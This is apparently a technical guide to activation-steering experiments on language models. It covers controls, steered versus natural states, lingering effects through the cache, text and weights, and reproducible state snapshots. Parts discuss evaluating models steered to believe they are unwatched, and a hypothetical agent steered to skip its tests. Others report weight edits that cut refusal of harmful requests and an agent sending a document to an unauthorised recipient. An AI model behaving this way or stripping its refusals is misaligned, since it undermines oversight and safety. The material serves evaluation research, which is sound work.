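| The experimental set-up did not cause the change | Sham run | Whether the vector's direction matters |
| Length alone does not explain the effect | Random vectors of equal length | Whether the tested vector is more disruptive |
| General disruption does not explain the effect | Random vectors of equal off-target KL | Which of many similar directions is responsible |
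| The effect has a direction | Reversed vector | Which part of the vector causes it |
| The effect depends on how the texts were labelled | Shuffled-label vectors, reported with their cosines | Other consistent differences between the texts |
| The effect follows the meaning of the answers | Reassigned answer letters and open-ended questions | Whether the meaning is broader than the label |
| The effect belongs to the named concept | Vector for a close rival, scored on the same answers | Overlap with rivals not tested |
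| Weakened refusal does not explain the effect | Unrelated trait vectors, and the tested vector without its refusal-related part | Safety mechanisms outside the part removed |

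## Whether a perturbed model is in a state it could reach by itself

Suppose an evaluator steers a model towards the belief that nobody is watching. The evaluator usually wants to know how the model acts when it forms that belief from what it reads. Controls can show that the vector's direction matters, but the steered model may still be in a condition that no conversation would produce. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

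- Control: the perturbation changes the answer.
- Specificity: the change depends on the perturbation's direction.
- State use: later computation takes the altered value and works from it, as it would from a value the model had computed itself.

Studies often show that a perturbation controls a behaviour and that its effect is specific, but this does not establish that the model uses the same state when unperturbed. Raj's vectors outperformed three kinds of control, but Raj says this does not make a direction the model's own unique representation of the behaviour.

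### An effect through an idle part of the network

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example in which steering works by a route that the network never normally uses. The network receives four numbers and has three units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)
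- unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The answer is A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural inputs, and the difference between the means of the two pairs is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
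| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, first case, minus v | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Adding v changes the answer and subtracting v does not, so the perturbation controls the answer and its direction matters. But the new answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. The experiment therefore shows nothing about how the network normally arrives at A.

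The steered network can also behave differently from the natural one in untested situations. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer, C, and a signal from the surrounding context. The steered activation switches to C once the signal passes 0.75, whereas no natural activation switches below 1. The two behave the same when the signal is weaker than 0.75.

Liu and Chen (2026) studied this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting idle routes in four language models, so they knew which perturbations relied on one. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than guessing at identifying the misleading perturbations. A better test holds each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This test worked well unless every neuron stayed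 within its usual range and only their combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful perturbations depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task for one method, which searched for a direction after excluding the most likely ones. Relying on such neurons is therefore a real risk, especially when an optimiser chooses the perturbation, but it does not seem to explain most successes.

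### Editing a state that the model uses

To show that a model uses an altered state, the experimenter needs a task where they know what should follow from that state. Benjamin Shih, John Winnicki and Eric Darve built one for *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a bit that depends on the order of the moves, so the model can't work it out just by counting them. The experiment used two sets of rules for the moves, one based on the quaternion group and the other on the dihedral group of order eight.

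The experimenters left the written text unchanged but altered the activation at the token for the current bit to resemble the activation for the opposite bit. They scored cases in which the next move should lead to different results from the original and edited states. The model's next bit followed the edited state in 80% of cases under the quaternion rules and 91% under the dihedral rules. The rate was about 2% for control edits in random or unrelated directions.

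An edit might also produce these results by pushing the model towards a particular answer. For example, if a model tracks a coin and an edit changes the stored state from heads to tails, the model should answer "heads" after the move "turn it over" and "tails" after "leave it". An edit that only made the word "heads" more likely would give the right answer after "turn it over" but the wrong one after "leave it".

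The move-swap control keeps the edited state fixed, changes the next move and checks whether the answer changes to match. Answers fitted the actual move more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points under the quaternion rules and 68 under the dihedral rules. If the edit had supplied a fixed answer, the gap would have been zero.

In another control, Shih and colleagues copied in an activation from a real run that contained the opposite state but had a different next answer. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and gave the copied run's answer in the rest. The main result was stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. It also held, less reliably under the quaternion rules, when the model wrote all the intermediate states itself. There, the final answer followed the edited state 72% and 85% of the time, counting only runs that were correct up to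 the edit.

A probe could read the current bit perfectly from the activations of any version of the model, including those not trained on intermediate states. In the versions without that training, though, the same edit left the next bit at chance. A probe's success at reading a property from an activation is therefore poor evidence that the model uses the property there.

### Steering that does not recreate the natural activation

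The same paper tests function vectors, which represent a task. On the quaternion task, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of new cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the dimensions the direct edit had changed. Later layers may have converted the vector into the stored state, but the similar success rates do not show that they did.

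Ordinary language tasks have no stored state with a known update rule, so Shih and colleagues tested a weaker prediction on them. If steering works by recreating the activation the model has when it performs the task, then copying in that activation should also work, and a steering vector scaled down to the size of the natural change should work too.

Qwen2.5-7B was tested on putting verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten examples with their answers shuffled, and the natural activations came from a matching prompt with the correct answers. The table shows how far each intervention shifted the model towards the right answer. One unit is the shift produced by copying the last token's natural activation at the chosen layer and all later layers. This copying made the right answer the preferred one on all 64 test prompts.

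| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation copied at the chosen and all later layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural activation copied at one layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Steering vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Natural change enlarged to the steering vector's size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's vector at the same size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
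| Random direction at the same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Vectors of natural size and a single copy of the natural activation both had almost no effect.

Steering controlled behavior in both Llama and Qwen. It was specific in Llama, where no other direction of that size had a clear positive effect, but not very specific in Qwen, where another task's vector worked at least as well. Neither result is evidence that the models use this state on their own. The effect disappeared when the experimenters subtracted the vector a few layers later.

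In a further test, the prompt specified which of two arbitrary labels meant "correct". Without steering, Qwen followed this assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. Reversing the assignment did not reverse the effect of steering, so the vector was not acting as a general signal for the correct answer.

These results concern one task and one layer in each model, and the choice of layer matters. The vectors came from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but the experimenters added them at layers 7 and 8. The natural change may have been small there because the model had not yet gathered much information about the task at the last token. The experiment shows that steering did not restore the natural activation at that token in those layers, but the model may still have a natural state for the task in later layers or across several tokens.

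### From induced to natural behaviour

Suppose that a vector built from messages about urgent deadlines makes a coding agent skip its tests. An evaluator might infer that the agent skips tests when it has a real deadline. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Adding the vector made the agent skip tests more often.
2. The increase depended on the vector's direction and did not come from general disruption.
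3. The vector represents deadline pressure, and not something else that its source texts had in common.
4. In every respect that affects testing, the steered agent is in the same state as an agent that has read about a real deadline.
5. Therefore, an agent that has read about a real deadline skips tests more often.

A baseline and the controls in the previous section can support the premises about the vector's effect, direction and meaning, but not the premise that the two agents are in the same state, which the conclusion also requires. That premise can fail even if the vector has a natural size. An agent with a real deadline can look back at the message that announced it, but the steered agent has no such message in its text. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that the effect of prompts varies across tokens, and ordinary steering lacks this variation.

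A perturbed model is almost never in exactly the same state as one it could reach by itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under standard assumptions about the model, a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. Prompts can produce only countably many activations, and the space of possible activations is continuous, so a shifted activation has zero probability of landing on one of them. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

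The result applies even to a push too small to change any answer, so it is less damaging than it sounds. The argument depends on whether the steered activation is close enough to a natural one to have the same consequences, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their experiments on three small models suggest a substantial gap between steered and natural activations, though. When they searched for the prompt nearest to a steered activation, they usually recovered the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

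There is also evidence that models partly correct unnatural activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that later layers move artificial activations towards the regions that natural ones occupy. When they steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B's answer to a harmless question into the region typical of refusals, the model refused, and the later, unsteered tokens also fell in that region. Steering may have started a natural refusal, but once an answer opens like a refusal, the text alone could keep later tokens in that region. Even if the later tokens did reflect a natural refusal, that would not show that the model's original reason for refusing was natural.

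### Evidence that would repair the argument

One remedy is to keep the added vector close in size to changes that occur naturally. The evaluator measures how much the activation changes when ordinary input introduces the property, then states the vector's length as a multiple of that change. Comparing the vector with the whole activation instead can make a large perturbation look small. If the activation has length 100 and the natural change has length 2, an added vector of length 20 is a fifth of the activation but ten times the natural change. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reports that a published steering method added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, far outside the natural range, and concludes that such experiments test whether the feature can control the model, not whether the model uses it.

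A straight push can leave the region of natural activations even when its end point is reasonable, so size is not the only consideration. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight steering with steering along a curve fitted to natural activations, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The curved path gave outputs closer to those of the unperturbed model. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength for each token so that the activation landed inside the target region. When they steered English web text towards Chinese, 6.6% of next tokens were in other scripts, compared with 8.2% under the best fixed strength.

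The property may still matter even if a natural-sized change at one layer has no effect. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, copying the natural activations once had no effect, but copying them at every later layer had a full effect. An evaluator should therefore also try natural-sized changes across several layers and tokens.

A further check is whether the results of adding a direction and ablating it agree. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Ablation bears more directly on natural behaviour because the model already shows the behaviour without an added vector. The two tests agreed in Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions, and directions fitted on separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity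 of 0.82.

Adding a direction and ablating it do not always give matching results. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, adding one direction in Llama was nearly enough to make the model decline to answer for lack of knowledge, but removing it at the token that named the subject barely reduced how often the model did so. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. A failed ablation is hard to interpret because self-repair can hide the loss, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that several features may produce the same behaviour. Matching results are therefore stronger evidence for the argument than conflicting results are against it.

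The most direct evidence comes from cases where ordinary input produces the same state. The evaluator can collect prompts that introduce the property to different degrees, then check whether behaviour changes as it did under steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did something similar for five personas, including a psychopathic one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the persona's style while steering it towards or away from the persona. A simple formula described the combined effect:

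log odds of an answer that fits the persona = a m + b + γ N<sup>1−α</sup>,

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Suppose that a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The unsteered model then needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because −4 + √16 = 0. At a steering strength of 1 it needs 9, and at 2 it needs 4. Steering thus has an exchange rate with ordinary text. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

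The formula held only for strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 for two of the personas and between −3 and 3 for the others. It also describes average answers to yes-or-no questions, and different internal states can produce the same answers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) offers some support for a closer match, because simple transformations of the activations reproduced most of a prompt's effect. For the coding agent, the best evidence would be real deadline messages that raise the rate of skipped tests by about as much as a natural-sized dose does. But an evaluator who can write such messages can use them to answer the original question without steering. Steering adds most when the match holds for situations that prompts can create and the evaluator wants to study one that they cannot. The evaluator then has to assume that the match extends to that situation, which is more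 reasonable if the method has been tested.

### What an unnatural perturbation can still show

The perturbation often need not be natural if the question is what the model is able to do. In the translation experiment, Llama had to choose between two answers from the same list of Spanish words, so a general push towards Spanish would not have helped it choose correctly. One fixed vector shifted it towards the right word across 64 new prompts. The vector did not contain a separate translation for each prompt, so the knowledge of the translations must have come from the model, even if its state was unnatural.

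The reply is weaker when the perturbation could contain the answer, as Subramani and colleagues' optimised vectors did. To show that a model has an ability, an evaluator should fix the vector in advance and test the model on new problems whose solutions the vector could not contain.

How much an ability matters for safety depends on who can bring it out. Anyone who can run a model with public weights can add a vector to its activations, so behaviour that appears only under steering is a risk in itself. Users of a closed model can usually change only the text they give it. As Mishra and colleagues argue, steering such a model successfully does not show that any prompt would have the same effect, so evaluators should report weaknesses to steering separately from weaknesses to prompts.

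## What remains after the perturbation is switched off

If an evaluator adds a steering vector to a chatbot's activations while the model processes tokens 101 to 150 of a conversation and then stops, the effect can continue through the cache entries for those tokens, the words the model wrote during that stretch, and any files it changed. An evaluator has to test these routes separately.

### Removing the vector within a single step

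An added vector might cause a lasting change before the model has finished the current token, because the layers after the hook read the steered stream and add their own outputs to it. In the two-number example, steering adds (2, 0) to (1, 4), which gives (3, 4). Suppose the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The stream is then (3, 5.5), whereas without steering it would have been (1, 4.5). Subtracting (2, 0) at this point gives (1, 5.5), so the second number is still 1 higher than it would have been without steering.

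In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih and colleagues tested whether the effects that remain after a perturbation is removed can sustain a behaviour. They added a function vector to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at the usual layer, then subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place whatever the layers in between had added. They built eight vectors per model from four word tasks and different portions of the data, and continued with the seven per model that clearly outperformed comparison vectors.

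In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network. The first layers at which much of the effect survived were 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. Even this late survival is weak evidence of a lasting task state, because comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer by layers 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama.

For most of the network, then, these vectors seem to work only while they are present. The subtraction may exaggerate this somewhat, because if later layers had already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it would push the residual stream in the opposite direction. With vectors this long, even a small excess could matter.

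Despite this result, ordinary steering leaves traces after a step ends. Evaluators do not normally subtract the vector after adding it, so it stays in the residual stream up to the last layer. Every layer after the hook computes the token's keys and values from the altered stream, and the software stores them for later steps.

### How the cache carries an effect forward

A later token's attention output is a weighted average of the stored values. If steering shifted the values of some earlier tokens by u, and those tokens receive a share A of the attention, the output shifts by

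A u,

leaving aside any change in the attention weights themselves. With a share of 30%, the later token receives 0.3u. If the conversation continues and the share falls to 10%, it receives 0.1u. The influence shrinks because other tokens compete for attention. It can also grow again if a new question draws attention back to the steered passage.

The same reasoning relates a long, weak perturbation to a short, strong one. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show that adding a vector with strength λ at several tokens has about the same effect on a later attention output as adding it at one of those tokens with strength

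β = λ × (attention on all the steered tokens) / (attention on the one token).

If the steered tokens together receive 40% of the attention and the chosen one receives 10%, steering all of them at strength 0.1 corresponds to steering only the chosen one at strength 0.4. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, the strength calculated this way gave the closest match of those tested. The calculation is exact only if the vector leaves the attention weights unchanged.

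Shih and colleagues' experiment with a known state offers direct evidence that an edit can affect later tokens through the cache. They edited the activation at one token so that it represented the opposite bit, and the model computed its next bit from the edited value. To find the path, they blocked attention from the later position to the edited token only in the 22nd layer. This removed 94% of the effect under the quaternion rules. Under the dihedral rules, the effect took several paths, and blocking four of them removed 69%.

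To clear the effect of steering, the evaluator has to recompute the cache from the first steered token onwards. Deleting only the steered tokens' cache entries leaves some of the effect in place, because tokens that came after the hook's removal attended to the steered ones and carry some of the effect in their own keys and values.

Testing with one bland question can also miss a leftover effect. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) contrasts two ways of carrying an earlier conversation into a later one. When the conversation is still in the context, attention recomputes its effect for each new question. A stored activation shift is a fixed average, so it can preserve only what is the same for every later question. A cache works in the first way, so a steered passage may have no influence on a question about the weather but considerable influence on a question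 related to the vector. Some of the test questions should therefore be about the subject of the perturbation.

### The same tokens with different caches

An experimenter has to hold the text constant to measure what the cache contributes. Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *Aborted but Not Forgotten* for AI agents whose software lets them try a step and undo it. The agent reads material that mentions a recipient for a document. The application then rejects the step and deletes the material from the transcript. The model next has to choose where to send the document, under instructions that authorise only one recipient.

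| Condition | What the model works from | Unauthorised recipient chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stale cache | Cache that still includes the deleted material, plus the final request | 25 of 63 cases |
| Rebuilt cache | Cache recomputed from the remaining text, plus the same request | 0 of 63 |
| Full restart | Remaining text, processed from the beginning | 0 of 63 |
| Material left in | Complete text, deleted material included | 25 of 63 |

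The 63 cases combine seven open models, three sources for the material and three degrees of insistence in its wording. The software always picked the most likely token, so chance played no part. In the two conditions with a stored cache, the model received identical tokens at the decision, and these did not include the unauthorised recipient, so only the cache could have caused the difference.

The stale cache and the complete text led to the same outcome in every case. This is expected, because a cache is a saved part of the model's computation on the text, so a model running on a stale cache computes as if nothing had been deleted.

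The stale cache was also longer than the rebuilt one, and the extra length alone could have affected the model. To check this, Zhang and Yang replaced only the recipient's name in the deleted material with an equal number of neutral tokens. With the name removed, none of the 25 changes in the model's decisions remained.

Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B changed their decision in all nine of their cases, Granite-3.3-8B in six and Qwen2.5-14B in one. The other three models, including the largest, never changed theirs, although their caches also contained the deleted material. Normal behaviour after a perturbation therefore does not prove that the cache is clean.

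Zhang and Yang deleted text and did not use a steering vector, so their figures cannot be used to predict how often a steered cache would change a decision. Their experiment does show that stored cache entries alone can change a decision, and Belitsky and colleagues showed the same by editing the cache directly.

Steering, unlike deletion, can also affect later runs through a shared cache. Some serving software shares cache entries between requests and looks them up by their text. Zhang and Yang exempt such caches from their warning, because a request without the deleted material will never match the entries that contain it. But a steered run and an unsteered run can begin with the same text, so unless the software also tracks steering, it may reuse the steered entries in a later baseline run. An evaluator can avoid this by turning off cache sharing during the experiment.

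### Text written under steering

A word changed by a steering vector can keep affecting a model's output long after the vector is removed. Zhu and Zhu steered models from the last token of the prompt and stopped after one to five tokens. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting the answer to a mathematics problem. These short interventions often had much of the effect of steering throughout the whole answer, and they damaged general abilities less.

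In one example, OLMo 3 7B was steered at a single token towards refusing a request for drug synthesis instructions. The model wrote "Sorry" and continued with a refusal. The word "Sorry" may entirely explain the rest of the refusal, since an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to decline.

The formatting results are harder to explain by the opening words. The model reasoned through the problem before stating its answer, yet the brief steering still influenced whether it put the answer in a box or in plain text. Something in the reasoning may have led to the format, or the later tokens may have depended on the altered cache. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect passed on through the generated text.

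A brief perturbation can also be strong. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength separately for each duration and found that a stronger perturbation could partly make up for a shorter one. A report that an effect outlasted a single steered token should therefore state the strength used at that token.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that an initial emotional tone remained detectable in the activations of several Qwen3 and Llama models for hundreds of later tokens, without any steering. It used probes trained to recognise seven basic emotions. The text that set the tone was presumably still in the context, so the models could keep attending to it. If a probe still detects an emotion a few hundred tokens after steering ends, the cache and the text may be enough to explain it, without a separate, persistent mood.

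A model can return to normal writing while an evaluator is still steering it, so normal writing does not show that the perturbation has gone. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics and kept the steering vector on. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question. The on-topic words it had just written did not fully explain why it stayed on topic.

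### Separating the cache from the text

An evaluator can extend Zhang and Yang's comparison to steering by varying the text and the cache independently. The evaluator first has the model write one answer with the hook on and another with it off, then runs each answer through the model twice, once with the hook and once without, and saves the four caches. The evaluator then removes the hook and has the model answer the same new question from each cache.

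| | Answer written without steering | Answer written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache computed without steering** | Baseline | Effect of the text |
| **Cache computed under steering** | Effect of the cache | Both effects together |

Suppose the vector promotes sycophancy, and the model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of later answers at baseline. If the rate is 23% with only the steered cache, 41% with only the steered text and 46% with both, most of the carry-over comes from the text. Rebuilding the cache would lower the rate from 46% to 41%. The evaluator would also have to remove the steered answer to get back to 20%.

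The evaluator should repeat this with many pairs of answers, because a single steered answer may be unusual. Combining a steered cache with an unsteered answer is somewhat artificial, since the steered model might never have written those words. The combination is useful for the same reason, and it also lets the evaluator test whether a model can report a past perturbation that left no trace in the text.

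### Whether a disturbed conversation returns to its course

The text matters more with each turn because the model keeps adding to it. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, studied this by feeding the output of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini back to it for 30 steps. Such loops tend to settle into a recognisable pattern, in this study a cluster of outputs with similar content. Kaplanski inserted a passage of text at one step and checked whether the loop moved to a different pattern and stayed there.

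Two undisturbed loops with the same starting prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling alone. After a disturbance, the figure levelled off at about 67%, so only about 32 percentage points of it were due to the inserted text. An evaluator who checks whether a conversation has returned to baseline also needs to compare undisturbed runs, because ordinary variation would otherwise look like a lasting effect.

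How long a disturbance lasted depended on how much of the conversation the software kept.

| Memory | Moved, and still outside the original cluster at the end | Moved, and still in the same new cluster at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | About 36% after 400 inserted tokens | About 16% after 5 to 400 tokens |
| Full history | About 50% after 400 tokens, 75–80% after 1,500 | About 50% after 1,500 tokens |

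When memory was limited, the inserted passage had usually dropped out of the context before the final measurement. This resembles a washout, but it results from the software's rule for discarding text. Even so, over a third of the loops at the highest dose tested under this rule did not return to their original cluster, presumably because the model's later output was by then keeping them away.

The results also depended on when they were measured. With full history, the share of loops still in their new cluster fell from 51% at a dose of 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, so larger disturbances appeared less durable. When Kaplanski ran the loops for another 50 steps, the dip shrank by 73% and was no longer statistically clear. Part of the problem was that the model had written little in response right after the insertion, so the "new cluster" at that point mostly reflected the inserted text.

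Loops recovered more often when the inserted text repeated one passage than when it combined different ones. At high doses, 54% to 58% of loops stayed away from their original cluster after repeated text, compared with 74% to 79% after varied text. Repeated material may be easier for the model to recognise as foreign.

Kaplanski disturbed the loops with text and did not change the activations directly. The clusters also reflect what the model wrote about more than how it behaved. The experiments therefore apply to what happens after steering has changed the text. They cover only gpt-4o-mini and one related model, both well behind current systems.

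The effects of an agent's actions can persist even after the whole conversation is deleted. If a steered agent writes "the user prefers to skip tests" in its notes, a new run that reads the notes will have that sentence in its context, even though the run has a new cache and no steering.

### Edits written into the weights

Because ablating a direction is a linear operation, an evaluator can build it into the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. The ablation then stays on, without a hook, until the evaluator reloads the original weights. Even after that, a conversation already in progress still has the text and cache that the edited model produced.

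In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made two such edits, one that suppressed refusal and one that shortened answers, to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They then trained the edited models further with either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the scores that a separate reward model gives its answers.

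The edit to refusal reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average across models. After reinforcement learning the rate was 7%, and the edit lost only 2% of its effect. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing this difference to the training methods, because the data also differed. The supervised data included direct examples of refusal, although these were only about 0.1% of the total.

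Glass and colleagues measured how much the weight matrices contributed along the ablated direction before the edit, after it and after training. On average, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed, and the highest figure was 0.79%. Training had therefore brought refusal back by some other route. The models may have used existing circuits that did not depend on the ablated direction, but the experiment did not identify them.

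The edit for shorter answers held up better on average. It reduced the average length from 108 tokens to 61, and supervised fine-tuning raised the average only to 69. The three Llama models kept the whole effect, but Qwen3-14B lost most of it and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Glass and colleagues therefore recommend retesting an edited model after any further training.

The return of refusal in these models shows that normal behaviour doesn't prove a perturbation is gone. SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of harmful requests before the edit and 62% after the edit and supervised fine-tuning, even though almost the entire edit was still in its weights.

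## Saving and reloading a model's state

Normal behaviour does not prove that a perturbation is gone, so the safest way to end an experiment is to discard the perturbed run and reload a copy of the state saved before the perturbation. That copy must include everything that influences the model's next token and, for an agent, everything its tools can read or change.

### What a snapshot contains

| What to save | What goes wrong without it |
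|---|---|
| Identity of the weights and of any adapters (small sets of add-on weights) | The model continues from a cache that a different model computed |
| Number format, software version and type of GPU | Rounding differs, and the output may differ with it |
| KV cache, or recurrent state in models that have one | The model continues from the wrong history, or has to process the text again |
| Token history | The software cannot rebuild or check the cache |
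| Position counters | The model treats new tokens as if they stood elsewhere in the text |
| Random-number state | Sampling picks different words from the same probabilities |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature | A change of settings looks like an effect of the dose |
| Active hooks, with their vector, strength, layer and tokens | A forgotten hook steers the baseline, or a steered run resumes without steering |
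| An agent's files | One branch of the experiment finds edits that another made |
| An agent's running programs | Work held in memory disappears, or no longer matches the files |
| An agent's notes and pending approvals | Information or permissions from one branch carry over to the next |

Some newer models replace part of their attention with a recurrent state, a running summary of fixed size that they update at every token. Software can shorten a KV cache by deleting its latest entries, but it cannot remove the latest tokens from a recurrent state. Su (2026), in *Execution-State Capsules*, took a model that uses both kinds of memory, saved its state after 4,096 tokens, and reloaded it in three ways. With everything restored, the next 48 tokens all matched the original run. With the KV cache restored but the recurrent state set to zero, 47 of the 48 tokens were wrong, including the first.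 The results were almost as bad with a recurrent state left over from another prompt.

Position counters can fail because several parts of the system keep separate ones. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) interrupted cache loading in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The program's index still listed parts of the cache that the interrupted load had not filled, and the rollback reset the position on the host computer but not on the GPU. In all ten runs, a second customer's request then led the model to write a tool call naming the first customer. Repairing only one of the two faults was not enough to prevent this.

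Each conversation needs its own random-number state, because servers process several conversations together in a batch and a reloaded conversation may land in a different position in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore ties the random numbers to the request instead of its batch position.

When an evaluator restores an agent to an earlier state, its files and running programs have to come from the same moment. According to *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), restoring only the files leaves a running program with data in memory that no longer exists on disk, while restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since it was saved.

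### The save, fork and reload procedure

1. Save. Pause the run when no tool is active and save everything in the table. Leave the last token of the prompt unprocessed, because otherwise the model has already computed its first prediction without the perturbation.
2. Record a reference. On a copy, compute a checksum of the saved state (a short number that almost certainly changes if any bit does). Also record the model's scores for every possible next token on a few fixed texts, some of them about the subject of the perturbation.
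3. Test the snapshot. Run an unrelated conversation over the live state, reload the snapshot and compare the result with the reference. Su used a test of this kind to look for missing parts.
4. Fork. Make a baseline branch, a sham branch and one branch for each dose. Give them all the same random seed, but separate copies of the files.
5. Run. Attach the hook in the sham and dosed branches, with the dose set to zero in the sham. Vary the order of the branches and keep the batch size the same.
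6. Discard. Move the results to a place the agent cannot read, remove the hook, and delete the branch's cache, text and files.
7. Reload and verify. Load the original snapshot and compare it with the reference. If they differ, set aside all results since the last successful check.
8. Repeat with new seeds and prompts.

All the branches share an unsteered cache of the prompt, so this procedure perturbs only the last prompt token and the tokens after it. To steer the whole prompt, the evaluator has to save the state before the prompt and have each branch process the prompt separately.

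The baseline and the sham often produce different text, even with the same seed. They should match exactly, because the sham adds zero times a vector, which leaves every activation unchanged.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in 2025, gives an extreme example. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

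(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1.

In the first sum, the 0.1 is too small to survive the rounding.

A GPU runs small programs called kernels to carry out operations such as matrix multiplication. A kernel may split a long sum into parts to keep all the GPU's processors busy, and the best split depends on how much other work there is. For a single request it might compute (a + b) + (c + d), and for a batch of four requests it might compute ((a + b) + c) + d.

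Horace He argues that the outputs vary mainly because a server groups each request with whatever others arrive at the time, so the batch changes. Engineers often blame processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the kernels in a language model's computation normally give the same bits every time they receive the same batch.

Horace He sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct versions. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

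A model's answers can also change with hardware and batch size. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format bfloat16, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters gave diverging answers to more than 90% of the problems in one mathematics test, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. On a harder test of 30 problems, the model's accuracy in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations.

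Tiny errors can have such large effects because the two leading tokens are sometimes almost equally likely. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so it picked "have" and continued differently.

There are several remedies:

- Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of He's answers were identical, but a separate speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version.
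- Fixed batch shapes keep the faster kernels and fill empty places in the batch with dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues also process each prompt separately, and their system handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant kernels did.
- Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller without removing them. Yuan and colleagues' version stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than 32-bit storage.

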